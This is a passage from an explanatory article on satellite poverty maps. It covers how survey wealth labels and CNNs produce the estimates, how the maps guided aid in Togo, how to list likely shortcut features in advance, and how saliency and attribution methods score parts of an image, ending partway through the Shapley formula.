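# Using saliency maps to look for shortcuts in satellite poverty models, and what the results mean for safety-critical AI

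## How a satellite image becomes a poverty estimate

Satellite poverty mapping estimates how rich or poor a place is from satellite images. Researchers train a neural network on images of villages where a household survey has measured living standards, then run it on villages that no surveyor has visited. Governments have already used the results to decide who receives cash. Researchers don't specify which features the network should use, so it is harder to find out what an estimate is based on. One common check is to compute an attribution map (saliency map), which scores each part of an input image by how much it contributed to the model's output. People often read these maps to look for shortcuts, which are visible features that correlate with wealth in the training data but not in other places, at other times or in other uses of the model.

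### Survey labels and shifted villages

The labels mostly come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme that has run more than 400 surveys in over 90 low- and middle-income countries since 1984 (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Poverty Mapping*). Interviewers record what a household owns, such as a television or a bicycle, along with its floor material, water source and type of toilet. A statistical procedure called principal components analysis turns these answers into one score by finding the weighted sum that varies most from household to household (DHS Program, *wealth index*). Families with a car also tend to have a flush toilet and a finished floor, so this sum runs from poor to rich, even though the procedure is given no definition of wealth.

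The score is the wealth index. It measures what a family has accumulated, which differs somewhat from what it can spend. In *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020) built their index from ten such questions. In the few countries where they could compare it with household consumption, the squared correlation between the two was about 0.5.

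Surveyors work by cluster, which is roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood. A cluster typically holds 100 to 300 households, and surveyors interview 20 to 30 of them. Researchers average those households' scores, so each cluster contributes a single number to the training data.

Each cluster also comes with a location, which is deliberately inaccurate. The surveys collect sensitive information, including HIV test results in some countries, and an exact location could help someone identify the respondents. *Geographic Displacement Procedure and Georeferenced Data Release Policy* (Burgert, Colston and colleagues, 2013) describes how a program moves each point in a random direction by a random distance. The limit is 2 km for urban clusters and 5 km for rural ones, except for a random 1% of rural clusters, which can move up to 10 km. The average shift is about 1 km for urban clusters and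 2.5 km for rural ones.

Yeh and colleagues cut a 6.72 km square around each published point, so if the point was shifted more than 4.75 km, the village lies completely outside its image. They estimated that the shifting lowers their model's r², the share of variation in wealth that it accounts for, by about 0.07. The shifting also makes any attribution map harder to interpret, because the roofs it highlights may belong to a neighbouring village where the surveyors interviewed nobody.

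### What the network does with the picture

To a computer, a satellite image is a stack of number grids, one for each band of colour, sometimes with infrared bands added. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides small grids of weights, known as filters, across this stack. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them and adds up the products. A filter with negative weights on its left and positive weights on its right gives a large number wherever dark ground meets something bright, such as the edge of a metal roof. Xie, Jean and colleagues (2015), in *Transfer Learning from Deep Features for Remote Sensing and Poverty Mapping*, write one layer of such a network as

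$$g = p(f(W * x + b))$$

Here x is the incoming grid, W holds the filters, the star stands for the sliding multiplication and b is a constant. The function f typically sets negative values to zero, and p pools neighbouring values into one, which shrinks the grid. Each layer's output is the next layer's input. Early layers respond to edges and corners, and later ones to textures and objects. The last layers condense the image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, which has 4,096 entries in Xie and colleagues' network.

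Training sets the network's weights. The network makes a prediction, then an algorithm calculates how much each weight contributed to the error and adjusts each one slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the filters respond to whatever helped with the predictions, which may be roads or something nobody would have thought to look for.

### Training on night lights

A network of this kind can have tens of millions of weights, and fitting them takes many labelled images. Poverty surveys supply too few. A national survey costs one to two million dollars, and most African countries go at least four years between surveys. The Ugandan survey that Xie and colleagues used covered 643 locations. Satellite measurements of night-time light cover the whole land surface, although they are a noisy proxy for economic activity (Yeh and colleagues put the r² between night lights and asset wealth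 at about 0.3). Xie and colleagues could label 330,000 daytime images with night-time brightness, roughly 500 for every survey location.

Jean, Burke and colleagues (2016) applied this idea to five African countries in *Combining satellite imagery and machine learning to predict poverty*. They started with a network already trained to sort ordinary photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, into 1,000 categories such as "hamster" and "weasel". Such a network has filters for edges and corners, which are useful in any picture, including satellite images.

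In the first stage, the researchers trained the network further to predict, from a daytime satellite image, how bright a place is at night. The network had to learn features of the ground that are associated with brightness at night. The researchers found that some individual filters responded to urban areas, roads, water and farmland, even though no one had labelled the roads in the images.

In the second stage they discarded the night-light prediction and kept the feature vector. For each survey cluster they now had a list of image features x and a wealth value y, and they fitted a ridge regression, which chooses weights w to minimise

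$$\sum_i (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2$$

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With thousands of features and only hundreds of clusters, a regression without the penalty could fit the survey data exactly, including the noise, and predict poorly for places outside the survey.

Training a network on night lights can produce better poverty estimates than the night lights themselves, because the poorest places are nearly all dark and brightness hardly separates one from another. Roofing material and distance to a town do vary among these places, and the network can learn to detect such features from brighter places, where they also vary. The improvement was smallest among the very poor. For consumption, the new model beat night lights in 81.3% of trials on clusters below the international poverty line,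 with an average improvement in r² of only 0.04. On clusters below three times that line, it did so in 99.5% of trials, with an average improvement of 0.12. Overall, the model explained 55 to 75% of the variation in asset wealth, depending on the country.

Later work found the two-stage method unnecessary, at least with more data and coarser images. Yeh and colleagues trained networks to predict wealth directly from daytime images and night lights, using data from nearly 20,000 African villages. Their best models outperformed the two-stage method even when trained on fewer than 1,000 villages.

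### Two measures of accuracy

Most of these studies report R², the share of the variation in wealth that a model explains. Suppose a survey scores the wealth of five villages from 0 to 100, and a model estimates those scores as follows.

| Village | Survey | Model | Error | Survey rank | Model rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 22 | +12 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 18 | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 30 | 31 | +1 | 3 | 3 |
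| D | 40 | 39 | −1 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 50 | 40 | −10 | 5 | 5 |

The model's squared errors add up to 250. Guessing the average, 30, for every village would give squared errors that add up to 1,000. R² is one minus the ratio of the first total to the second, here 1 − 250/1,000 = 0.75. A perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0.

Rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) measures only how well the model orders the villages. The model has swapped A and B, so two villages are each off by one rank. With d for the difference in rank and n for the number of villages, the formula is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), which gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Adding 20 points to every estimate leaves the order and ρ unchanged, but R² drops to −1.25, far worse than guessing the average. Rank correlation therefore suits a charity that wants to find the poorest hundred villages, but not a programme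 with a fixed poverty line, which needs the estimates themselves to be accurate.

In the example, with a poverty line at 20, the estimate for village A, the poorest of the five, falls above the line, so the village gets nothing. Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026) found the same problem across 38 African countries in *Beyond Point Predictions*. Their model reaches an R² of 0.75, near the top of the 0.56 to 0.76 range they collected from eight recent papers. Yet when they drew a line at 20 on a 100-point index, the model misclassified 20% of the neighbourhoods truly below the line as above it. To be right 90% of the time, the model had to give a range instead of a single number, and the median range was 28.7 points wide. Around the average neighbourhood, a range that wide runs from a basic floor and few possessions to a television and a refrigerator.

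### Newer models

Another way around the shortage of labels is the satellite foundation model, a large network that learns from unlabelled images before being adapted to a particular task. In *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026) trained one such model, Tempov, on three million pairs of Landsat satellite images. Each pair shows one settlement at two different times, so the training favours features that don't change with the season. The researchers then adjusted the model with survey data. It reached an R² of 0.63 across Africa and averaged 0.66 in separate tests in Kenya, Nigeria and Bangladesh. (These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.75 above, since the surveys and test procedures differ.) Tempov also needs relatively few labels. In Malawi, for example, it did about as well with 144 labelled images as rival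 foundation models did with the entire survey.

The other approach does not train a model on survey labels. In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level*, Sarmadi, Hall and colleagues (2025) used a general-purpose language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. They cite the abrupt shutdown of the DHS programme as one of their reasons. They took one image for each of 608 Tanzanian clusters and showed GPT-4o every possible pair, 184,528 in all, asking which place was wealthier. A vague question gave inconsistent answers, so their final prompt told the model to look at infrastructure, the number of floors in buildings, greenery and amenities such as paved roads. About 14.5% of the pairs produced no usable answer. A statistical model for pairwise comparisons combined the rest into one overall ranking.

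GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.56 with the survey, compared with 0.78 for a CNN trained on wealth data and 0.59 for a conventional model using features that human experts had identified. GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so its score is weak evidence of what a current model could do. Some of the wealthy places it ranked as poor were dense settlements with a small-scale layout and very little greenery. The researchers' prompt had named greenery as a sign of wealth, which may have caused these errors, but the study did not test this or collect the model's reasons for its choices.

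### Cash that follows the map

Togo used satellite-based wealth estimates to help decide who received emergency cash. In April 2020 its government launched Novissi, an emergency programme that sent money by mobile phone to people who had lost work in the pandemic. When the government wanted to extend the programme to the rural poor, it had no register of them, and the last census, from 2011, contained nothing on household wealth. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues worked out a solution with the government, which they describe in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (2022). They averaged satellite-based wealth estimates for 2.4 km squares, weighted by population, within each of the country's 397 cantons and picked the 100 poorest. A second model then used phone records to pick individuals within those cantons. About 57,000 of some 580,000 residents received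 money, according to Innovations for Poverty Action's *Using Mobile Phone and Satellite Data to Target Emergency Cash Transfers* (2021).

Aiken and colleagues estimated that the phone model missed 53% of the people it should have reached, compared with 59 to 78% for the alternatives available to the government. The 53% covers only the second step. A destitute family in the canton that the satellite map ranked 101st was excluded before the phone model was applied, whatever its call records showed. Nigeria's government, like Togo's, used machine-learning poverty maps to choose areas for emergency cash transfers. In the University of Edinburgh's *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, Gary Watmough and colleagues warn that such maps can look precise and still misrepresent living conditions, which would send scarce money to the wrong places.

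Innovations for Poverty Action gives metal roofs and good roads as examples of patterns the Togo model could link to wealth, and certain types of terrain and weather as examples it could link to poverty. A metal roof costs money almost anywhere, but dry ground may go with poverty in one country and have no relation to it across the border. Night lights have a similar weakness. In southern Nigeria, gas flares at oil sites shine brightly over places that are not rich, and Yeh and colleagues found that their model seemed to ignore the flares only when it also had daytime images. Testing a model on unseen villages from the same region will not show whether it relies on a sound link to wealth or an accidental one, as long as both hold there. A model can therefore be accurate because of patterns that will fail in the next country, and its R² will not reveal the problem.

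## Deciding beforehand which features would be shortcuts

An attribution map can show that a wealth estimate depended on a patch of bare ground, but not whether that is a problem. Someone has to judge what bare ground has to do with wealth, and that judgement is more useful if they make it before seeing the map.

Once a map has highlighted something in a satellite image, people can almost always connect it to wealth. A road could bring trade, bare ground beside it could mean poor soil or land being cleared for building, and a river could mean irrigation or floods. With this much freedom, no map could count as evidence against the model. Listing the possible shortcuts before looking at the maps removes some of this freedom, much as registering the main outcome of a drug trial stops researchers from reporting whichever outcome happened to improve. A useful entry names the feature, why it goes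 with wealth, when that link would break, and which part of the image the map should highlight if the model relies on it. An entry for gas flares might say that burning gas is bright, that few people live beside it, and that the map should highlight the oil site.

A list of possible shortcuts made beforehand covers only the features its writers thought of. Studies that give a model named features, such as the distance to the nearest city, have the same limitation. *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that these studies' conclusions about what predicts wealth vary with the features the researchers chose.

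### When a proxy becomes a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, formally defines shortcuts. A task maps input features to a target, and the relevant features are those that solve the task in the intended way. A correlation between the target and any other feature is spurious, and a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on a spurious correlation. In the survey's running example, a model should tell landbirds from waterbirds by their bodies but uses the background, because waterbirds usually appear in front of water.

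This works for birds because the bird is in the picture, but satellite images don't show wealth itself. As Tan and colleagues stress, satellite data record traces of how people live, and researchers have to infer poverty from those traces. If only wealth itself counted as relevant, no feature would be relevant and every successful poverty model would be using shortcuts.

For poverty mapping it makes more sense to ask whether a link holds where people will use the model. Every visible feature is a proxy, something that tends to go with wealth without being wealth, and it becomes a shortcut if that link doesn't carry over. For a feature f that is either present (1) or absent (0), and wealth y, the quantity to compare is the gap in average wealth

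$$\Delta = E[y \mid f=1] - E[y \mid f=0]$$

once in the training surveys and once where the model will run. Suppose villages with metal roofs score 20 points higher than other villages in the training surveys. If the gap is 18 points in the region where an aid programme will operate, the roof is a sound proxy there. If it is 2 points, the roof is a shortcut, and a model that relies on it will rank villages wrongly. Measuring the second gap takes survey data from the new region, which is usually what is missing. So most entries on the list are judgements about where a link is likely to break.

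The same feature can therefore be acceptable for one purpose and a shortcut for another. The survey notes that if the task were to classify habitats instead of birds, the water would be relevant and the bird would be the distraction. Similarly, the difference between town and countryside is a reasonable basis for a national poverty map but useless for choosing among the neighbourhoods of one city.

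The survey also separates correlations that exist in the world from those that data collection creates, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. The link between cities and wealth exists in the world, since cities are richer than villages in most countries. A link between haze and wealth might exist only because the images of a rich region were taken in a hazy month. Haze is easy to rule out in advance, because nobody using a poverty map would want it to depend on haze. For links that exist in the world, whether they count as shortcuts has to be argued separately for each place and use.

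### Five groups of candidates

The list should also record how much of the image each feature covers. An attribution map can single out a gas flare but not haze, which covers every pixel. Experimenters who planted a blur across whole training images found that attribution maps were little help in detecting it.

| Candidate | Why it goes with wealth | How the link could break | Extent in the image | Could a map show it? |
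|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofs, roads and building density | They cost money, and denser places often have more business | A housing campaign changes the roofs; a slum is dense and poor | Separate spots; density covers a neighbourhood | It can show that buildings matter, but not which property of them |
| Lights from mines, ports or gas flares | Lit places usually have electricity and business | Few people live near the light | One spot and the glow around it | Yes, though the glow may spread over a village |
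| Settlement size and the urban-rural divide | Towns are usually richer | The programme covers only a city, or only villages | Much of the image | Only in part, because the map highlights the same buildings either way |
| Location recognised from soil or vegetation | Regions differ in average wealth | The model moves to a new region, or has to rank villages within one | Most of the background | Hardly, because it resembles a sensible use of farmland |
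| Haze, season, sensor and image processing | Chance, or the way researchers paired images with surveys | New images come from another month or satellite | The whole image | No |

Most people hope a poverty model uses roofs, roads and density, but these features can also stop tracking wealth. Inter Press Service reported that 120,000 Rwandan families lived under thatch in December 2009, when the government launched a campaign to eliminate thatched roofs. Such a campaign can change a family's roof much faster than its income. According to Bower (2019), metal sheeting rose from 54% to 67% of Rwandan roofs over three survey rounds, the last in 2017, while thatch fell from 2% to nothing. The National Institute of Statistics of Rwanda reports that 76% of households had corrugated iron roofs in 2024 and counts the rise as a sign of better housing.

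Most of the increase in metal roofs up to 2017 came from a decline in clay tiles, which fell from 43% to 33%. Inter Press Service describes clay tiles as the roofing on more sophisticated brick houses and iron sheets as the roofing on simpler mud-brick ones. A model trained where metal replaces thatch could therefore overestimate the rise in wealth. In Kigali, the capital, 99% of roofs were metal by 2017, so roof material could hardly distinguish rich neighbourhoods from poor ones.

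**Lights without residents.** *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) points out that extra steel production adds more visible light than extra software production. It also reports lights off the coast of South Korea from fishing boats that use bright lamps to attract squid. For Nigeria, *OpenHamoye* (Oduntan, 2026) reports an average brightness of 6.861 in Rivers State, where oil companies flare gas, and 6.676 in Lagos State, which has more than three times as many people.

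Light connected with mining can reflect real economic activity, though, as it did in Ilakaka, in southern Madagascar. Satellite data showed no lights there up to 1998, the year of a large sapphire and ruby discovery nearby. Over the next five years the lights spread quickly, and the former truck stop grew into a trading town of roughly 20,000 people. The list therefore has to specify suspect sites rather than include all light near a mine. *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development* (2024), a study of Peru, used the coordinates of mines to remove the pixels that contained them.

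*Illuminating the Global South* (Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the older night-light satellites spread light into neighbouring pixels and could misplace it by up to 3 km, almost half the width of the images Yeh and colleagues used. A saliency map of the night-light band could therefore highlight a village because of a nearby gas flare. If a model takes only daytime images as input and night lights served as its training labels, the flare's glow is not in the input. The model may instead have learned what an industrial site looks like by day, and the map would highlight storage tanks and large roofs.

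**Settlement size.** *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) covers ten countries. In eight of them, the rank correlation between wealth and being urban was between 0.51 and 0.77. In India and the United States it was only about 0.3, so a model that relied on this link would lose much of its accuracy there. The images make the link easy for a model to use. Aiken and colleagues summarised them using filters with random, untrained weights, and two rural places still came out much more alike than a rural place and an urban one. They suspect that much of the accuracy of national poverty maps comes from distinguishing urban areas from rural ones, since accuracy is lower within each. An attribution map has trouble showing this, because it would highlight the houses whether the model was estimating their number or assessing the quality of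 their roofs.

**Recognising the place.** A network could also recognise a region by its soil or vegetation and predict that region's average wealth. This can raise its score a lot when regions differ widely in wealth. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that have to work in new conditions, includes survey data from 23 African countries, whose average wealth runs from −0.4 to +0.8 on the index. If a test set had equal numbers of villages from two countries at those extremes, each country's average would lie 0.6 from the joint average of 0.2, so the variance between countries would be 0.6² = 0.36. With an assumed variance of 0.64 within each country, a model that recognised only the country could reach an R² of 0.36/(0.36 + 0.64) = 0.36 without learning anything about any particular village. Most pairs of countries are closer together than this, so the usual gain is smaller.

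The problem affects saliency maps as well as accuracy scores. *Geo-SMILE* (2026) warns that a feature can appear important because of where researchers observed it. A saliency map that highlights reddish soil might come from a model that uses the soil to identify the country, or from one that uses it to estimate how well crops grow there.

**Haze, season and sensors.** Six satellites produced the night-light record from 1992 to 2013. Their readings differ, and a single satellite's readings sometimes change as its sensor ages. Henderson and colleagues add that the operators changed the sensor's amplification without recording the setting. If later surveys find richer households and the later images come from a newer sensor, the difference between the sensors predicts wealth in every pixel. For candidates like this, it is better to plan a check other than a saliency map from the start, such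 as testing the model on images from another sensor or month.

### Experts and a network judge 608 Tanzanian clusters

People with long experience of a region seem well placed to write the list and to judge whatever the maps highlight. Sarmadi, Wahab and colleagues (2024) tested how well such people can judge wealth from satellite images in *Human bias and CNNs' superior insights in satellite based poverty mapping*. They recruited 102 experts, half of whom had done fieldwork in sub-Saharan Africa for more than ten years. The experts sorted images of the same 608 Tanzanian clusters that GPT-4o later ranked into five classes, from poorest to richest. At about 0.6 m per pixel, the images showed individual houses, and the experts could zoom in and out.

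The researchers compared these ratings with three models. For the first two, people scored every image for features suggested by the literature and by specialists on Tanzania, such as roofing material, greenery, road width and farm size. A logistic regression and a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) learned from the survey how to combine the scores. The third model was a CNN, pre-trained on night lights, which received images at only 10 m per pixel.

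| Method | Exact class | Within one class | Matthews correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Logistic regression, expert-defined features | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| Random forest, expert-defined features | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
| CNN | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.38 |
| Random guessing | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.00 |

The last column measures agreement between the true and estimated classes, where 1 is perfect and guessing scores about 0. By this measure, the experts did no better than chance. *Welfare estimations from imagery*, an earlier preprint on the same clusters, reported an even lower rate of exact matches between the experts' estimates and the survey, at 115 of 608 (19%).

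To find out which features mattered, the researchers removed them from the logistic regression one at a time. They started with 13, having already dropped image colour because it nearly duplicated greenery. Accuracy rose as features went, until only three remained, and then fell sharply. Building density always survived to the end and greenery usually came second. Third place varied between roofing material, roofing condition and the presence of vehicles. Road width, road surface and building size, all of which sound like reasonable signs of wealth, added little. (This doesn't make them unrelated to wealth, since the features overlap and one can stand in for another.)

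The experts' ratings also followed building density, greenery, road coverage and roofing condition most closely. So they were looking at mostly useful features and still got the answers wrong. Sarmadi and colleagues think the main cause was a habit of choosing classes near the middle of the scale. The experts could hardly separate the richest places from the rest. The regression on expert-defined features did this fairly well, which suggests that the experts knew which features mattered but not how to weigh them.

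Whether a saliency map looks plausible to experts is a weak standard for judging it. A car is smaller than one of the CNN's pixels, and the condition of a roof would be hard to see, yet the CNN beat everything else. Sarmadi and colleagues infer that it found larger-scale features that the experts don't know about or can't measure. If a map highlighted one of these features, an expert might well call it odd, but it could still be valid.

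The accuracy figures don't establish that it is valid, however. The models were trained on survey results from other clusters, whereas the experts relied on experience. The CNN's images also covered a wider area than the experts saw, about 2 km by 2 km, so some of its advantage may come from the surroundings. The researchers split the clusters at random, so the training and test sets could include villages from the same region, and recognising that region would have helped the CNN. Its lead of 0.10 over the random forest could come from a real discovery, a shortcut, or both.

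### Correcting for industrial light in Phnom Penh

Building density was the best expert-defined feature in Tanzania, but a related measure, population density, is a poor guide to poverty in Phnom Penh. *Learning Multidimensional Urban Poverty Representation with Satellite Imagery* (Park, Lee et al., 2025) compares population density and poverty rates across the city's districts. Ou Ruessei Ti Bei is denser than Veal Sboy, but their poverty rates are similar. Kantaok is about as urbanised as Veal Sboy but much poorer. Unplanned growth can also produce settlements that are both crowded and deprived. A model that learned in rural Tanzania to treat density as a sign of wealth could therefore be relying on a shortcut when applied to a city like this.

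Park and colleagues have the same worry about night lights, because industrial zones and large infrastructure can be bright but have few residents. Their system trains three networks on daytime images. One learns about the distance to schools, hospitals, banks and city halls, another predicts the average floor area of buildings, and the third predicts the brightness of night lights. A random forest combines their outputs to estimate how many poor people live in each district.

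The correction for misleading lights changes the images that the night-light network trains on. The system divides each image into patches. For every patch $P_i$, the floor-area network supplies an attention score $A_i$, a measure of how much weight it gives that patch. The system then applies the rule

$$\hat{P}_i = \begin{cases} P_i & \text{if } A_i \ge \tau \\ \text{average of neighbouring high-attention patches} & \text{if } A_i < \tau \end{cases}$$

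with the threshold τ set so that it replaces the lowest-scoring 30% of patches. The night-light network then has to predict brightness without whatever was in them. Park and colleagues call this a backdoor adjustment, a term from causal inference. It ordinarily means comparing cases that share the same value of a confounder, a factor that influences both of the things under study.

The method assumes that patches useful for estimating floor area are also the ones really linked to poverty. This is doubtful for the sites that act as shortcuts, such as factories. A factory has an enormous roof, so the floor-area network may give it a high score and leave it in the image.

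The measured gain from the adjustment is small. Across 50 random splits of Phnom Penh's 96 districts, the full system reached an average R² of 0.4798 without the adjustment and 0.4886 with it. Leaving out the night-light network gave 0.4754, so night lights added only about 0.004 without the adjustment and 0.013 with it. Each test set held only about 19 districts, so a difference this small is weak evidence that the adjustment helps.

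Park and colleagues also tested how well models transferred between Phnom Penh, Dhaka and Cape Town. The average correlation rose from 0.318 for a model based on night lights alone to 0.384 for their full system. That improvement comes from all three networks together, so it can't be credited to the adjustment. They tested the adjustment separately only within Phnom Penh, where the training and test districts share the same mix of homes and industry. A shortcut causes errors when that mix changes, so a better test would train the system in one city, with and without the adjustment, and compare the two versions in another.

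## Computing an attribution map for a wealth prediction

After listing the suspected shortcuts, we score the parts of the image. Different scoring methods can give different results about whether a model relies on a suspected shortcut. We can see why using a model with only three inputs.

Suppose a model estimates a village's wealth from roof cover, road cover and haze, each measured from 0 to 1:

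$$f = 0.5 \cdot \text{roofs} + 0.3 \cdot \text{roads} + 0.8 \cdot \text{haze}$$

For a village with values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the estimate is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.85. In a weighted sum like this, a natural score for each input is its weight times its distance from a reference value, as Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) explain in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*:

$$R_i = w_i (x_i - \tilde{x}_i)$$

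The reference values $\tilde{x}_i$ form the baseline, an image that stands for "nothing to explain". The baseline could be an image of zeros or the average training image, which here has values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5.

| Input | Weight | Village | Score against zeros | Average image | Score against average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roofs | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Roads | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
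| Haze | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.85 | | 0.29 |

Haze gets almost half of the total when the baseline is zeros, which makes the model look badly flawed, but nothing when the baseline is the average image, which makes the model look fine. Both columns are correct. The last column divides up the 0.29 difference between the model's estimate for this village and its estimate for the average image, which is 0.56. This village has average haze, so haze can't explain any of that difference. But the model still depends on haze. If haze rose to 0.9, the estimate would rise by 0.32, more than roofs and roads contribute together in the last column.

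### Following the gradient

A neural network has no fixed weight for each pixel. The nearest equivalent is the gradient, the rate at which the estimate changes when one pixel changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, turned it into a map by taking the largest absolute value across the colour channels c at each position:

$$M_{ij} = \max_c \left| \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ijc}} \right|$$

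Computing the gradients takes one backward pass through the network, much like the one used to adjust the weights in training, except that it continues down to the pixels. In the three-input model, the gradients are the weights, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, so haze has the largest gradient for every village.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that has already had its full effect. Suppose an estimate rises from 0 to 1 as roof density x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At a density of 2 the gradient is zero, so the roofs don't show up on the map, even though they raised the estimate from 0 to 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) use this function in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* to argue that plain gradients are unsuitable as attributions.

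Plain gradient maps are also speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that the gradient at a pixel can fluctuate sharply between two images that look identical to a person. Their remedy is to add random noise to the image n times and average the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} M(x + \varepsilon_k), \quad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

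Noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values worked well, and the maps hardly changed beyond 50 copies, so a map takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. Smilkov and colleagues judged the results by eye and acknowledged that the speckle might be an accurate picture of what the network does. If a poverty model relies on scattered pixels, smoothing could hide that. *AdaptGrad* (2024) points out that the noise also pushes some pixels outside the range of values an image can have, so part of the average comes from impossible images.

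Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, deals with flat regions. It starts at a baseline image x′, moves in a straight line to the real image x, and averages the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

In the roof-density example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance travelled, 2, gives a score of 1, the full rise in the estimate. In a weighted sum, the gradient is constant, so the formula reduces to the one used for the table above.

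The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), which is called completeness. In practice a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, so Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the scores add up to roughly the right total. That check would catch an inaccurate approximation, but both columns of the haze example pass it. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers found counterexamples to the original claims that integrated gradients is unique, and it provides new sets of conditions that only integrated gradients satisfies. Someone with no reason to require those conditions can use another method.

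### Keeping only what raises the estimate

Guided backpropagation produces much cleaner maps by changing the gradient calculation. In ordinary backpropagation, the signal passes back through a unit only if the unit was active for this image. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, added a second condition, that the returning signal itself be positive:

$$R_l = \mathbf{1}[a_l > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{l+1} > 0] \cdot R_{l+1}$$

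Here $a_l$ is the unit's activation, $R_{l+1}$ is the signal arriving from the layer above, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a pixel feeds two active units with weight 1 each, and the units affect the estimate with weights of +2 and −1.5. The true gradient is 0.5. Guided backpropagation blocks the negative signal and gives 2.

So the result is no longer a gradient, and Springenberg and colleagues call it an "imputed version". *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes it as showing which pixels are evidence for the presence of features that influence the output. A pixel stands out only if a path connects it to the output on which every unit is active and every derivative is positive. The map has the same resolution as the image and takes one backward pass to compute.

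Grad-CAM works with larger areas. The last convolutional layer of a network produces a stack of coarse grids, or feature maps, each recording where the network detected a certain pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, weight each feature map $A^k$ by its average gradient over the grid's Z cells, add the maps up and set negative totals to zero:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \max\left(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A^k\right)$$

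Grad-CAM needs only part of a backward pass. Some of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used end in a grid of 14 by 14 cells. If that grid were stretched over an image 2.24 km wide, each cell would be 160 m across, enough to hold a whole block of houses. A cell can also respond to things outside its borders, because each layer combines information from several adjacent positions in the previous layer.

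The weights have a simple meaning in networks that average each feature map over the whole image and then take a weighted sum of the averages. For these,

$$f = b + \sum_k w_k \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = b + \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k A^k_{ij}$$

The estimate is the constant b plus a sum over cells, and Grad-CAM shows each cell's share of that sum before the negative values are removed. This arithmetic therefore mostly explains a close match between the summed map and the prediction, such as the correlation of 0.99 in *Towards Explaining Satellite Based Poverty Predictions with Convolutional Neural Networks*.

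Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. A pixel needs a high value in both to stand out, so the result shows fine detail within the areas that Grad-CAM highlights. Selvaraju and colleagues compared each method's maps with how much the network's output changed when they hid patches of 2,510 photographs. The rank correlation was 0.261 for Guided Grad-CAM, 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.168 for guided backpropagation. This supports their claim that their maps are more faithful to the network than guided backpropagation maps, but 0.26 is still weak agreement.

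### Hiding parts of the image

Hiding patches is itself an attribution method, called occlusion. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. For a region R, the score is

$$S_R = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus R})$$

where the second term is the estimate with R hidden. In one photograph, covering a dog's face sharply lowered the probability of the correct breed, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball", which was also in the picture.

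Occlusion needs no access to the network's internals, and its scores are differences between predictions that anyone can reproduce. But it is slow. Moving an 8-pixel square 4 pixels at a time over a 224 by 224 pixel image takes 55 × 55 = 3,025 runs of the model. It also underrates features that occur many times. If a village has 200 metal roofs and a few dozen are enough for the model to predict high wealth, hiding any one patch changes the prediction little, so every roof gets a low score.

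Shapley values address this by hiding regions in every possible combination. They come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. With N regions, the score of region i is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N - |S| - 1)!}{N!} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

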